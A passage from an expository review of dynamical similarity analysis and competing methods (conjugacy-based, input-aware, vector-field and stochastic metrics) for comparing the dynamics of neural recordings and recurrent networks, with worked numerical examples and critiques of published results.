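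The angular distance ignores the overall size of the matrices, so it can miss differences in how fast patterns fade. Suppose every pattern in one system is multiplied by 0.9 at each step, and every pattern in another by 0.5. The formula with C gives a distance of about 0.57, but the angle is zero because one matrix is a multiple of the other. A theorist who thinks the rate at which experiences fade is part of their structure should not use the angular form alone.

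### DSA and conjugacy

In the August 2023 preprint, Ostrow and colleagues wrote that DSA "may be capturing" similarity in the topology of the dynamics, and that they hoped to prove the connection in later work. The version published that year says that DSA quantifies how far two systems are from being conjugate. Its supplement restates a proof that conjugate systems have the same Koopman eigenvalues, and sketches an argument that the converse holds within the region of states leading to a single attractor. DSA therefore gives zero for conjugate systems only if the fitted matrices approximate the Koopman operators well enough.

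The two fading rules show why that condition matters. The rules x → 0.9x and x → 0.5x are conjugate, yet a fit to recordings of x gives matrices with the single entries 0.9 and 0.5, which are 0.4 apart. This is consistent with the theorem because the Koopman operator of the slower system, x → 0.9x, also has 0.5 among its eigenvalues, since the measurement |x|^6.58 halves at every step. But every past value of x is a multiple of its present value, so delays add only multiples of x, not nonlinear measurements such as |x|^6.58, and the fit yields only 0.9.

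So two conjugate systems can have a DSA distance above zero, even with perfect data and a perfect search. In this example, DSA works more like a test for smooth conjugacy. That may be an advantage for a structuralist, since plain conjugacy does not depend on rates of fading. Testing for conjugacy itself requires a different tool, and Godara and colleagues have since proposed one.

### Two networks that produce sine waves

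Ostrow and colleagues tested whether DSA needs both the delays and the fitted matrix by removing each in turn. They compared two recurrent networks, whose units feed back into one another. One was a plain ("vanilla") network, and the other was a gated recurrent unit, in which learned gates control how much of the old state survives each step. Both had learned to produce sine waves at a range of frequencies. In both, the activity settled into a closed loop for each frequency, but the loops were laid out differently in the two networks.

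They scored the pair in four ways, all with the angular distance:

| Comparison | Delays | Fitted matrix | Found the networks highly similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procrustes distance on average trajectories | No | No | No |
| Procrustes distance on delay-embedded trajectories | Yes | No | No |
| DSA on the original data | No | Yes | No |
| Full DSA | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Procrustes distance fails even with delays because a delay vector treats a segment of the trajectory as a single point, and comparing those points is still a comparison of shapes. DSA fails without delays, which is consistent with the six-step wave, where a fit to present values alone made a steady oscillation look like decay. Another comparison, using only the strength of each frequency in the networks' activity, also put the networks far apart, at 1.41 on a scale from 0 to π.

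The test involved one pair of networks, and the paper reports no separate check that the two were conjugate. The test shows that DSA needs both ingredients to produce the result Ostrow and colleagues expected. They assess whether DSA's results are correct in larger tests, on networks whose attractors were already known.

### What the analyst has to choose

The user chooses the number of delays and the rank, and published settings vary a lot. Ostrow and colleagues reduced the activity of networks trained on a memory task to ten dimensions, then used 75 delays and rank 100. They used 10 delays and rank 1,000 for one set of ring-shaped attractors. They recommend choosing values that let the model predict well without making the computation too slow. When they varied both settings on ten of the memory networks, prediction improved with more delays and higher rank but soon levelled off, and they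 conclude that the exact choice is unimportant. But they were measuring how well each model predicted its own network, and two settings that predict equally well could still produce different distances between networks.

*Tutorial 5*, a teaching notebook by Ostrow and Murphy, provides code in which the user also sets the interval between delays and the kind of matrix allowed for C. If C can be any invertible matrix, not just a rotation or reflection, the score tests whether the two linear models are conjugate, but it is no longer a metric. By default, the notebook uses a single measurement per unit with no past values, which is the version that failed on the sine-wave networks. The code also rescales both matrices to the same overall size before searching for C, which removes the difference between uniformly slow and uniformly fast fading.

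### Eigenvalues alone, and a faster search

Searching for C takes most of the effort, but the analyst can avoid it by comparing only the eigenvalues. The analyst pairs the eigenvalues of A₁ with those of A₂ to minimize the sum of the squared gaps. The result is a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set of points must move to match another. Redman and colleagues used it in 2023 to compare how networks learn. Ostrow and colleagues prove that it equals the DSA distance, apart from a constant factor in some definitions, when both matrices are normal. For matrices with real eigenvalues, this means that their eigenvectors are at right angles. The matrices in the hand-computed example are normal, and pairing 0.9 with 0.9 and 0.5 with 0.9 leaves gaps of 0 and 0.4, so the distance is again 0.4.

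When the eigenvectors are not at right angles, the shortcut loses information. The matrix with rows (0.9, 0.4) and (0, 0.5) has the same eigenvalues as A₁, 0.9 and 0.5, but its eigenvectors are 45 degrees apart. The eigenvalue distance between the two matrices is zero, while the full formula gives about 0.31. (Because of whitening, the angles that enter a real DSA score depend on which states the system visited as well as on its rule.)

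Behrad, Ostrow and colleagues (2025), in *Fast dynamical similarity analysis*, kept the full comparison but reduced the computation it needs. Their method, fastDSA, chooses the rank automatically by discarding patterns too weak to stand out from noise. The cutoff is a multiple of the median strength of all the patterns, and the multiple comes from random matrix theory. They tested this rule on the Lorenz system, a chaotic system with three variables, after spreading its activity over 128 simulated channels. The rule recovered the correct rank of three, even under moderate noise, but it can set the rank slightly too high when there is very little noise.

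They also replaced the search for C. The original program is slow because it forces C to be exactly orthogonal after every step. One new version penalises departures from orthogonality instead of forbidding them, another moves only along the surface formed by the orthogonal matrices, and a third, called Landing, allows small departures while continually correcting them. In two tests on simulated ring networks, Behrad and colleagues report that fastDSA ran about 15 times faster than DSA and was just as insensitive to changes of shape and as sensitive to changes in the attractor. Elsewhere the paper gives factors of about 100 and 150 for the same tests, so the size of the speedup is uncertain.

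In another test, Behrad and colleagues generated pairs of matrices in which one was a rotated copy of the other, so the true distance was zero, and counted how often each method reported a distance below 0.001. The penalty version and the surface version became unreliable once the matrices were larger than two by two. Landing got below 0.001 more often than the original DSA did, and they recommend it for most uses. A small positive distance between two large systems may therefore come from the search rather than from any difference in their dynamics.

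Behrad and colleagues also compared fastDSA with an eigenvalue-only method. They built two nonlinear systems with identical eigenvalues but different eigenvectors and simulated each from many starting points. All three versions of fastDSA separated the two systems, while the eigenvalue method struggled to. The eigenvalue method was also less sensitive when a line of stable states turned into a ring, and it got worse as they added noise. Users still have to set the number of delays and the interval between them, and Behrad and colleagues list this dependence as a key limitation of both their method and the original.

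## Where dynamical similarity analysis misjudges, and what has been proposed instead

DSA looks for a rotation or reflection that turns one fitted matrix into the other, but conjugacy does not require the relabelling of states to be a rotation or reflection. Godara and colleagues argue that a match under rotation is neither necessary nor sufficient for conjugacy. If they are right, DSA can judge two systems different when they share a transition rule and judge them the same when they do not.

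### Relabellings that are not rotations

Take two systems whose states are pairs of numbers. The matrix A₁ of the first has rows (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.5), so its two numbers fade independently. The matrix A₂ of the second has rows (0.9, 1) and (0, 0.5), so the second number also feeds into the first. The difference disappears under the relabelling

h(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ − 2.5x₂, x₂).

If the first system starts at (1, 1), it moves to (0.9, 0.5), which h maps to (−0.35, 0.5). Applying h first takes (1, 1) to (−1.5, 1), which the second system also moves to (−0.35, 0.5). The two results match for every starting state, so the systems are conjugate by a linear map.

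The DSA distance between the two matrices is nevertheless large. Any square matrix is the sum of a symmetric part, whose entries mirror each other across the diagonal, and an antisymmetric part, whose mirrored entries have opposite signs. Rotations do not mix the two parts. A₁ is symmetric, so the antisymmetric part of A₂, with entries 0.5 and −0.5, adds 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 to the squared distance whatever rotation we choose. The symmetric part of A₂ has eigenvalues of about 1.24 and 0.16. The best rotation lines these up with the eigenvalues of A₁, 0.9 and 0.5, leaving two gaps of about 0.34 whose squares add another 0.23. The distance is √0.73, or about 0.85.

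That is more than twice the distance of 0.4 between A₁ and a system in which both patterns fade by a tenth per step. Those two systems are conjugate only in the loose sense that ignores rates of fading. The formula therefore puts two systems that differ only in their coordinates further apart than two that fade at different rates.

A relabelling h of the states also converts measurements, turning a measurement v on the second system into the measurement v(h(x)) on the first. When h is a conjugacy, this conversion carries one Koopman operator onto the other. Whether the conversion is a rotation depends on how the analyst weights the states, for instance by how often they occur in each recording. Godara and colleagues show that it is a rotation exactly when h carries the first system's weighting onto the second's. With equal weights along a line, the conversion is a rotation for the mirror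 image h(x) = −x but not for h(x) = 2x. In the worked example, h turns a round cloud of states into a slanted one, so giving both systems the same round weighting does not make the conversion a rotation.

Whitening uses each recording's own weighting, so a full DSA run would find zero distance between A₁ and A₂ if the two recordings visit corresponding states and the analyst keeps every pattern. Whitening helps less when the recordings cover different states. It can also fail when the relabelling is nonlinear, because a short list of measurements on one system may then convert into measurements missing from the other's list. Behrad and colleagues still assume that equivalent systems align by an approximately orthogonal transformation, so the objection also applies to fastDSA.

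A structuralist might not consider the 0.85 an error. The two fading patterns lie at right angles in the first system and along lines about 22 degrees apart in the second. If the angles and distances between states determine how similar two experiences are, these systems have different structures. A conjugacy that preserves distances must be a rotation or reflection, possibly with a shift of origin, but because of whitening, DSA does not test for that relation either.

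### Operators that match when the systems do not

Godara and colleagues illustrate the opposite failure with two systems called Bernoulli shifts. A state of the first is a row of coin tosses, written as 0s and 1s, that extends endlessly in both directions from a marked place. The rule moves the row one place to the left. The second system works the same way with three equally likely symbols, 0, 1 and 2.

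The simplest measurement on the first system is +1 if the marked place holds a 1 and −1 if it holds a 0. One step later, it takes the value the next place would have given, so the Koopman operator moves the measurement over by one place. Products move the same way, so the product of the measurements at places 0 and 3 becomes the product at places 1 and 4. Apart from the constant, the measurements therefore form endless chains, and the operator moves each measurement one step along its chain. The three-symbol system also has infinitely many chains, and the chains of the two systems can be paired one to one. This pairing preserves lengths and angles among measurements and matches the two operators exactly.

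The systems are still not conjugate. A conjugacy would match the states that return to themselves after n steps. In the first system those are the rows that repeat a block of n symbols, and there are 2ⁿ of them. In the second there are 3ⁿ. After one step, for example, only the all-0 and all-1 rows are unchanged in the first system, while the second has three such rows. (Godara and colleagues attach an extra bit that never changes to each state, which doubles both counts.)

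The pairing of chains is not a relabelling because it does not preserve multiplication. When we convert measurements by relabelling states, we get the same result whether we multiply two measurements before or after converting them. An arbitrary rotation of measurements may not have this property. For example, it could swap a constant measurement with one that varies from state to state, which no relabelling can do.

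A fit to recordings would not distinguish the shifts either. Suppose an analyst records the symbol at the marked place at each step, then fits a linear model to delay vectors, which list the most recent symbols. Each new symbol is independent of all the earlier ones, so the best linear prediction is the average. After centring, the fits for both shifts give the same matrix, which predicts zero for the new symbol and moves the old ones down the list.

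The proof shows that matching Koopman operators do not guarantee conjugacy. It is weaker evidence about how often DSA is too lenient in practice, because Godara and colleagues ran no experiment in which DSA gave a low distance to two systems that were not conjugate. The shifts are also unusual because every state follows a strict rule but the recording looks random. Ostrow and colleagues sketched a converse for systems whose states lead to a single attractor, which does not cover the shifts. Godara and colleagues reply that even in the single-attractor case the fitted measurements need not be related by a rotation, but this objection is again that DSA is too strict.

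### Conjugacy-based similarity analysis

Godara and colleagues propose to search over relabellings of states instead of rotations of matrices. In their conjugacy-based similarity analysis (CSA), the user supplies a family of candidate relabellings h_θ, where θ is an adjustable number or list of numbers. For each candidate, the program takes a set of sample states x and uses regression to find the matrix P_θ that best predicts the second system's measurements at h_θ(x) from the first system's measurements at x. If F and G are the two fitted Koopman matrices, the score is

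d(F, G) = min over θ of ‖P_θF − GP_θ‖ / ‖P_θ‖.

The numerator is zero when converting the measurements before advancing a step gives the same result as converting them after. P_θ need not be square, so the two systems' measurement lists can differ in length. For A₁ and A₂, with the family h(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ + θx₂, x₂), the search would give θ = −2.5 and a score of zero.

The first test of CSA used the logistic map, x → kx(1 − x), a one-variable system that settles to a fixed point at k = 2 and is chaotic at k = 4. Ten values of k gave ten systems, and the relabelling h_θ(x) = x + θ sin(πx) turned each into a conjugate twin. Each method produced a table of distances among the ten originals and another between originals and twins. The two tables would be identical for a measure that did not depend on coordinates. As θ rose from 0 to 0.30, the correlation between the tables stayed close to 1 for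 CSA and fell below 0.5 for DSA. CSA also recovered the value of θ used to make the twins.

In a second test, the systems were identical, but one side used waves as its measurements and the other used polynomials. CSA's correlation with the reference table was 0.977 and DSA's was 0.671. A DSA user would not normally create such a mismatch on purpose, but delay embeddings can produce one because the program chooses the patterns separately for each recording.

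The third test therefore used delay embeddings, with 100 delays and rank 20. Godara and colleagues took systems that contract steadily towards ½ and relabelled them with curves that wiggle up and down across the interval. CSA's distance between a system and its relabelled version never exceeded about 0.08. DSA's distance, scaled for rank, rose from zero to between 0.5 and 0.8 as the wiggles grew, and a gap between the two methods remained even when the rank was raised as far as 99. However, Godara and colleagues' version of DSA keeps the patterns at their original strengths, whereas Ostrow and colleagues' version whitens them, so this test does not show how large the gap would be for DSA as first published.

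The conditions of all three tests favoured CSA. The family of relabellings always contained the true one, and in the delay-embedding test the program also used the systems' known rules to compute their measurements at any state it chose, whereas nobody has such a rule for a brain region. Godara and colleagues say they aimed to isolate a mathematical point, not to supply a finished tool. For larger systems they suggest, but did not test, families built from invertible neural networks. CSA is not a metric, and a high score may mean only that the family left out the right relabelling.

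### Separating a system from its inputs

DSA can also err when the coordinates are right, because it fits a model in which the next state depends only on the system's own past, whereas brains and most artificial networks also receive input. For example, suppose a system keeps half of its state at each step and adds an input, x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + u(t). If the input is fresh noise at every step, a fit without delays gives a coefficient of 0.5. If the input changes slowly, keeping nine-tenths of its value from one step to the next, the same fit gives about 0.97. The system then seems to keep about 97% of its state at each step, although the extra persistence comes from the input. Two people who hear different music could therefore get different DSA matrices even if the same transition rule governed both brains.

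InputDSA, which Huang and colleagues presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, fits the model

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t),

where A describes the system's intrinsic dynamics and B describes how the input enters. In the one-number example, including u in the fit recovers 0.5 for A and 1 for B.

The program compares two systems by their responses to a pulse of input. The pulse produces a change B immediately, AB one step later, A²B after that, and so on. The program finds the rotation or reflection that best aligns the two systems' lists of responses, and can then use it to compare the two A matrices and the two B matrices separately. It can find this alignment directly, as in ordinary Procrustes analysis, without the slow search that DSA requires.

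Recording only some of a system's units causes another problem. Input that reaches an unrecorded unit affects the recorded ones a few steps later, and ordinary regression (DMDc) puts some of that delayed effect in the input matrix B when it belongs in the state matrix A. Huang and colleagues' alternative, SubspaceDMDc, uses a method from control engineering to infer the hidden state from past measurements and inputs before estimating the matrices.

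Their main simulation combined two versions of A with two versions of B to make four mildly nonlinear networks. Each had 20 dimensions, of which the analysis saw two, and ran four times with different inputs. A good measure of intrinsic dynamics should group the 16 runs by A, and a good measure of input should group them by B. The silhouette score rates such groupings, with 1 the best possible. One sample set of networks gave these scores:

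| Method | Grouping by intrinsic dynamics | Grouping by input |
|---|---|---|
| DSA with delays | 0.60 | Cannot compare inputs |
| InputDSA with DMDc | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| InputDSA with SubspaceDMDc | 0.94 | 0.83 |

The SubspaceDMDc version consistently separated the groups best across 100 random sets. Including the inputs by itself helped only a little (0.68 against 0.60), and most of the gain came from allowing for unrecorded units.

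Researchers often do not know the true input to a brain region. Huang and colleagues found that the distances stayed well correlated with the correct ones until the noise in the supplied input was about as strong as the input itself. When they replaced the input with random numbers in networks trained to control reaching movements, the distances between intrinsic dynamics were still preserved. They count this as robustness, but it may also mean that the input had little influence on the intrinsic scores in that task, which would make it an easy test.

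They then applied the method to 15 networks trained by reinforcement learning to steer simulated flies to the source of an odour. The five best networks found the source in 20 to 65 per cent of trials, and the five worst never did. The successful networks responded to input in similar ways to one another and differently from the failures. The intrinsic dynamics of the two groups did not differ significantly, so a measure that ignored inputs could not have located the difference between them.

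The brain recordings came from rats that listened to clicks on both sides and turned towards the side with more. Luo and colleagues, who collected the data, had identified a moment in each trial when, judging by its brain activity, the rat commits to a choice. InputDSA detected a change in both the intrinsic dynamics and the response to clicks at that moment. Afterwards, activity faded more slowly on its own, and the input's ability to change the state fell by a median of about 48 per cent. This agrees with Luo and colleagues' account of a shift from gathering evidence to holding a decision. But nobody knows the true A and B for a rat, so this agreement supports InputDSA less strongly than the simulation does. The DMDc version did not detect the shift.

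Mai and Clarke (2026), in *Analyzing the Dynamics of WSBM-based Echo State Networks using InputDSA*, went back to DMDc because SubspaceDMDc became numerically unstable on networks with fixed recurrent connections and produced distances above a million. InputDSA also assumes that input adds to the state, and it has difficulty separating the two when the input is a function of the state. It still aligns systems by rotation, so Godara and colleagues' criticism that this is too strict applies to it as well.

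### DSA against static measures

None of this shows that static measures would do better. In *Dynamical Similarity Analysis Can Identify Compositional Dynamics Developing in RNNs*, Guilhot, Wójcik and colleagues (2024) compared DSA with Procrustes distance and centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the pattern of similarities among one system's states with the pattern among the other's. They looked for cases where they could say in advance how a good measure should behave.

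In the first test, they added two different samples of noise to the same stretch of a chaotic Lorenz trajectory and then reduced the noise in steps. The dynamics were the same throughout, so a good score should have stayed constant. DSA's score changed by 0.017, Procrustes distance by 0.039 and CKA by 0.045. They then mixed a second trajectory into one of the copies and gradually faded it out, so dissimilarity should have fallen in a straight line. A straight line accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in DSA's scores, 97 per cent for Procrustes distance and 96 per cent for CKA.

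Guilhot and colleagues call this at most "a very slight advantage", and even that may overstate it. DSA also changed less than the others in the second part, where the score was supposed to change, so its steadiness under noise may partly reflect a narrow range of scores. It also ended furthest from zero when the two systems were most alike.

The second test gave a clearer result. Driscoll and colleagues had shown that recurrent networks solve a compound task by combining the dynamics they use for its parts. For example, one part might be to remember through a delay which of two stimuli was stronger, and another to choose the weaker one. Guilhot and colleagues trained 72 networks in each of several ways and compared them with networks that had learned the compound task freely. They expected similarity to be lowest for untrained networks, higher for networks trained beforehand on some of the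 parts, and highest for networks trained on all of them. DSA was the only measure that ranked the networks in that order.

DSA was also the only measure by which more dissimilar networks tended to differ more in accuracy, but the relation was weak, accounting for 12 per cent of the variation. It distinguished between networks that shared no training tasks, some or all, but not between finer degrees of overlap. Accuracy is also a crude guide to how a network works, since two networks can make the same number of mistakes for different reasons.

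Guilhot and colleagues also applied DSA to Mamba, a more recent network design, and found that trained and untrained networks were about equally similar to the freely trained ones. They suggest that Mamba learns such simple tasks mainly in its output layers and leaves its recurrent dynamics almost unchanged. That may be right, but the scores would look the same if DSA were insensitive to the changes that training makes in Mamba. Deciding between the two explanations requires examining the networks' rules independently of DSA.

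### Comparing the arrows directly

Some newer methods do without the linear approximation. DFORM, described by Chen, Vedovati and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Dynamical Models Through Diffeomorphic Vector Field Alignment*, trains a neural network to find a smooth relabelling φ, with a smooth inverse, that lines up two vector fields. If dx/dt = f(x) and dy/dt = g(y) are the two rules, the aim is

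Dφ(x) f(x) = c(x) g(φ(x)),

where Dφ(x) is the matrix of φ's derivatives, which converts an arrow at x into an arrow at φ(x), and c(x) is any smooth positive function. This is orbital equivalence combined with a smooth relabelling. The score is based on the average cosine of the angle between converted arrows and target arrows, so it equals 1 when they all point the same way.

By default, DFORM leaves c free and so ignores speed, which does not suit a theorist who thinks duration belongs to the structure of experience. DFORM can find relabellings that are not rotations, including the one between A₁ and A₂ once we write those rules in continuous time. It also gives the user the relabelling, so a structuralist can check whether it preserves distances.

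DFORM needs the vector fields, so it applies to trained networks and to models fitted to brain data but not to recordings alone. *DFORM* (2024), an earlier account of the method, left systems of different dimensions for later work, but the newer version can map a large system onto a small template. Chen and colleagues used this to find repeating cycles in models fitted to human brain scans, and the cycles agreed well with those found earlier by simulation. They also describe Sagodi and Park's Dynamical Archetype Analysis, which learns a smooth relabelling too but matches timed trajectories, and therefore speed as well as direction.

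MARBLE works on a smaller scale. In *Interpretable statistical representations of neural population dynamics and geometry*, Gosztolai, Peach and colleagues (2023) cut the flow of neural activity into local patches and train a network to place them in a common space, where patches with similar flow lie close together. The distance between two systems is the least total movement needed to turn one collection of patches into the other. The researchers report consistent results across artificial networks and across animals. MARBLE matches collections of local flow patterns, and a good match does not by itself provide a single map from the states of one system to those of the other.

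No method has become standard. *A Spectral-Grassmann Wasserstein metric for operator representations of dynamical systems* (2025) proposes another way to compare fitted operators, arguing that no existing method was theoretically sound, robust and efficient all at once.

### Reading a score

Godara and colleagues conclude that neither a small nor a large DSA distance clearly shows whether two systems perform the same computation. That conclusion is fair when the test is for conjugacy. A low distance shows that the two fitted models are nearly rotated copies of each other, so the recorded activity fades and oscillates in much the same way in both systems. The systems may still differ in ways the measurements missed, as the Bernoulli shifts do, or their inputs may make two different rules look alike. A high distance may come from different rules, but also from different inputs, a relabelling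 that is not a rotation, or a failed search.

To narrow down why a DSA distance is high, a researcher can compare the eigenvalues alone, which gives a distance of 0 for A₁ and A₂. When a matrix's eigenvalues are all distinct, any other matrix with the same eigenvalues is a linear relabelling of it. So if the full distance is high but the eigenvalue distance is close to zero, a change of coordinates is a likely explanation. A researcher can also run one system repeatedly, with different inputs and starting states, to measure how large a distance can arise without any change of rule. This baseline is needed because the DSA distance stayed well above zero in Guilhot and colleagues' tests even when the two systems were nearly identical.

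For a structuralist who requires a distance-preserving conjugacy, a high DSA distance is more informative than a low one. If such a map relates two systems, and the recordings cover all the units and run through corresponding states, the delay patterns of one system are a rotated copy of the other's and the true DSA distance is zero. A distance well above the baseline is therefore evidence that no such map exists, provided the search is reliable and the inputs are matched. A low distance is much weaker evidence that one does exist, because whitening removes most of the information about similarity.

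## Networks that match in geometry or in dynamics but not in both

Researchers can build artificial networks with known transition rules and check whether those that match in geometry also match in dynamics. They often do not. For example, networks with different rules can trace the same average path through state space. Networks can also have the same attractors but very different distances between them.

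### Three ways to reach one decision

The three networks that Galgali, Sahani and Mante described in 2023 have matching average trajectories. They model a monkey watching moving dots and reporting their main direction with an eye movement. The motion is ambiguous, so the monkey has to gather evidence over time, and each network does this differently. The first has an attractor for each answer and an unstable point between them, so a small lead for either answer grows even without further evidence. The second has a line attractor, a line of states at which the network can rest, so it holds the evidence gathered so far. The third has a single stable point, and its state leaks back towards that point unless new evidence keeps it away.

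Each network's state is a pair of numbers. In the version that Nejatbakhsh and colleagues simulated, the two-attractor network follows

dx₁/dt = −0.6x₁³ + 2x₁ + θ,  dx₂/dt = −x₂ + θ,

where θ is 0.1 or −0.1, depending on which way the dots move. Without θ, x₁ would stay constant at 0 and at about ±1.83. A small displacement from 0 grows at a rate of 2, while one from ±1.83 shrinks at a rate of 4. In the single-point network, x₁ and x₂ decay at rates of 0.5 and 1 when there is no input.

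A simplified case, in which each network's state is a single number, shows how tuned inputs can make the average trajectories coincide. Each of the three networks multiplies its state by a fixed number at each step and then adds its input, and all three have to follow the path 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 1. A multiplier of 1.5 represents the two-attractor network near its unstable point.

| Network | Multiplier | Inputs that produce the path | Size of a 0.1 disturbance three steps later |
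|---|---|---|---|
| Two attractors | 1.5 | 0.1, 0.15, 0.15, 0.1 | 0.34 |
| Line attractor | 1 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Single stable point | 0.5 | 0.1, 0.25, 0.45, 0.7 | 0.01 |

The unstable network needs only weak input because it amplifies the evidence it already has, while the leaky network needs strong and rising input to replace what it loses. An observer who sees only the average path cannot tell which of the three networks produced it.

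### Following a disturbance

The last column of the table does tell them apart. Call the multiplier a, the input b(t), the average state m(t), and the amount by which one trial departs from the average r(t). The average and the single trial then obey

m(t+1) = a m(t) + b(t),
m(t+1) + r(t+1) = a(m(t) + r(t)) + b(t).

Subtracting the first line from the second leaves r(t+1) = a r(t). The input cancels, so how a disturbance grows or fades depends only on the network's own rule.

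Neural activity varies randomly from trial to trial, and an experimenter can use this variation instead of causing the disturbances. Galgali and colleagues subtract the average from each trial and fit matrices that predict how the remainder, called the residual, changes from one moment to the next. In a nonlinear network, the effect of a disturbance depends on the network's state, so they fit a separate matrix for each time and each choice.

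They measured how much this helps by comparing the arrows in pairs of vector fields, where a cosine of 1 means the arrows point the same way. When they combined each network's rule with its input, the average cosine was between 0.94 and 0.99 for every pair. For the residuals, it was 0.58 between the line attractor and the single point, 0.27 between the two-attractor network and the line attractor, and 0.02 between the two-attractor network and the single point.

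Galgali and colleagues then applied the method to recordings from the prefrontal cortex of two macaques that performed the dot task, with 164 sessions from one animal and 80 from the other. The residuals faded at every stage of the trial, and faded faster around the eye movement. An unstable point like the one in the two-attractor network would have made them grow. The recordings count against the idea that the prefrontal cortex amplifies small leads on its own, though another area could amplify them and pass on the result. The average trajectories also rotated strongly during eye movements, and Galgali and colleagues attribute the rotation to inputs from upstream areas.

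Residuals have limits as evidence about a rule. If the rule carries every trial steadily in one direction, that drift cancels along with the input. The analyst also cannot locate the rule's fixed points without knowing the input. If random variation in the input persists from one moment to the next, the residuals fade more slowly than they would under the recorded area's own rule alone. In one simulation, the recorded area had no internal dynamics, and its residuals reproduced those of the area that fed it. This bias makes activity look less stable than it is, so it does not undermine the finding that the monkeys' residuals were stable.

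### When only the averages match

Ostrow and colleagues tested DSA on the three kinds of network. They simulated 100 networks of each kind with randomly chosen parameters, took 200 noisy trajectories from each, and fitted models with 100 delays and rank 50. They then drew two maps that place similar networks close together, one using DSA and the other using Procrustes distance between average trajectories. Only the DSA map separated the three kinds.

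The comparison was unequal because it applied DSA to single trials but Procrustes distance only to their averages. The single trials also differ in geometry. If random noise with a variance of 0.01 is added at each step of the simplified networks, the variance across trials after three steps is about 0.083 in the unstable network, 0.03 in the line network and 0.013 in the leaky one. The clouds of states have the same centre but different sizes, so an analyst could separate the networks without looking at transitions.

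Stochastic shape metrics compare such clouds. *Representational dissimilarity metric spaces for stochastic neural networks* (Duong, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) introduced them because comparisons of average responses ignore the scale and shape of the noise. The metric uses the single rotation or reflection that best aligns the two systems across all moments. At each moment, it adds the squared distance between their averages to a squared distance between their covariances, and the analyst chooses how much weight each part gets. When the state is a single number, the covariance part compares standard deviations, which in the example are 0.29, 0.17 and 0.11 after three steps.

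Duong and colleagues designed the metrics for noisy responses to fixed stimuli. *Disentangling Recurrent Neural Dynamics with Stochastic Representational Geometry* (Lipshutz, Nejatbakhsh and Williams, 2024) showed in two examples that the metrics also separate a network's own contribution from that of its input, though they have no explicit notion of time. The total distance is a sum over time points, so shuffling the time points of both recordings in the same way would leave it unchanged, as with Procrustes distance. A structuralist who compares only static geometry could therefore tell Galgali and colleagues' networks apart by comparing the spread of states as well as the averages.

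Tuning the noise as well as the input makes a harder case. In the simplified networks, suppose the noise in the line network has variances of 0.01, 0.0225 and 0.051 over the three steps, and the noise in the leaky network has variances of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.075. The variances across trials then match those of the unstable network at every step. The covariance between the state after one step and the state after two still differs: it is 0.015 in the unstable network, 0.01 in the line network and 0.005 in the leaky one. (The trick would not work the other way round, since added noise cannot reduce the unstable network's spread to that of the leaky one.)

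Causal optimal transport distance uses such covariances, so it could still separate the full networks after Nejatbakhsh and colleagues had tuned the networks' noise. DSA could also separate them, but only with a good choice of delays and rank. The tuned networks have the same averages and the same spread at every moment, but differ in how their state at one moment predicts their state at the next. They come much closer to "same geometry, different dynamics" than the original example does.

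### An early state that settles a later one

Another of Nejatbakhsh and colleagues' examples compares two neurons that both start at 0. The first neuron's activity takes a random value with a standard deviation of 0.5 at the first step, then triples. The second neuron's activity stays at 0, then takes a random value with a standard deviation of 1.5. Both end with the same distribution. The Procrustes distance is zero and the stochastic shape distance is 0.5, while the causal distance is √(1.5² + 0.5²), or about 1.58. If the first neuron's random value gets smaller and the amplification grows to compensate, the stochastic shape distance approaches zero but the causal distance approaches 1.5.

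The neurons visit nearly the same states, but only the first neuron's faint early activity determines what comes next. Nejatbakhsh and colleagues found the same in a model of the motor cortex, in which preparatory activity builds up along one axis and then rotates into the axis that controls movement. They compared it with a system that contained only the movement signal. As they scaled the preparatory activity down, Procrustes distance and the shape metric fell to zero, while DSA and the causal distance levelled off.

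DSA is not always the more sensitive measure. Nejatbakhsh and colleagues also studied two text-to-image models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step. They gave each model ten prompts, such as "bird" and "car", and recorded 60 trajectories of internal states in each of three runs per prompt. They expected a good measure to give smaller distances between runs with the same prompt than between runs with different prompts. The shape metric and the causal distance did so, and both depended mainly on the prompt rather than on the model. Procrustes distance and DSA showed no such pattern. When they converted the average trajectories into pictures, the pictures for different prompts were largely indistinguishable. Much of the relevant information therefore lay in the variation that averaging removed.

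Recordings from animals provide a related case, in which the distances between activity patterns stay constant while the activity changes. Spaak, Watanabe and colleagues (2017), in *Stable and Dynamic Coding for Working Memory in Primate Prefrontal Cortex*, recorded from four monkeys that had to remember a location and later look at it. The population activity changed as the animals saw, stored and acted on the location, but the representational geometry remained stable. If four locations correspond to the corners of a square, the square can rotate in state space without changing any of the distances. A structuralist can welcome this result because it suggests how a remembered location could keep its character while the underlying activity changes. But a brain in which the square stayed still would have the same distances, so the geometry at each moment does not show whether the activity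 is changing.

### One memory task, many geometries

The opposite mismatch appears in networks that learn the three-bit flip-flop task. Three inputs deliver occasional pulses of +1 or −1, and each of three outputs must show the sign of the latest pulse on its own input. A typical network stores the eight possible combinations of signs as eight attractors arranged like the corners of a cube. A pulse moves the state from one corner to another.

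Ostrow and colleagues trained 240 such networks, each with 50 units. Each network had one of four architectures, which differ mainly in how gates control the flow of activity, and one of two activation functions, which convert a unit's total input into its activity. They also varied the learning rate and the random starting weights, and kept only networks that performed the task accurately. They then gave all the networks the same 64 input sequences.

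On average, three dimensions captured 95.9 per cent of the variation in a network's activity, as expected of a cube. Procrustes distance still grouped the networks by architecture and by activation function, and a simple classifier could identify both from the distances with high accuracy. With DSA, the distances were close to zero, the groups mixed together, and the classifier did little better than chance.

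Low DSA distances alone would be weak evidence that the networks share a rule, because all the networks received the same pulses and DSA does not separate a system's own dynamics from the effects of its input. Earlier work that examined the attractors themselves provides better evidence. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues compared the geometry and fixed points of large numbers of networks on three tasks. The geometry varied significantly with architecture and activation function, while the topology of the fixed points varied far less.

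Their linear analyses also found similar mechanisms. Networks that produced sine waves used essentially linear oscillations, and networks that had to add up evidence from one source while ignoring another used linear integration. But the number of dimensions used for integration and the importance of nonlinear effects differed between architectures. The networks' dynamics were therefore similar in their broad organisation but not in every detail of their rules. Fixed points could be compared only between networks that had the same number of them, as the vast majority did.

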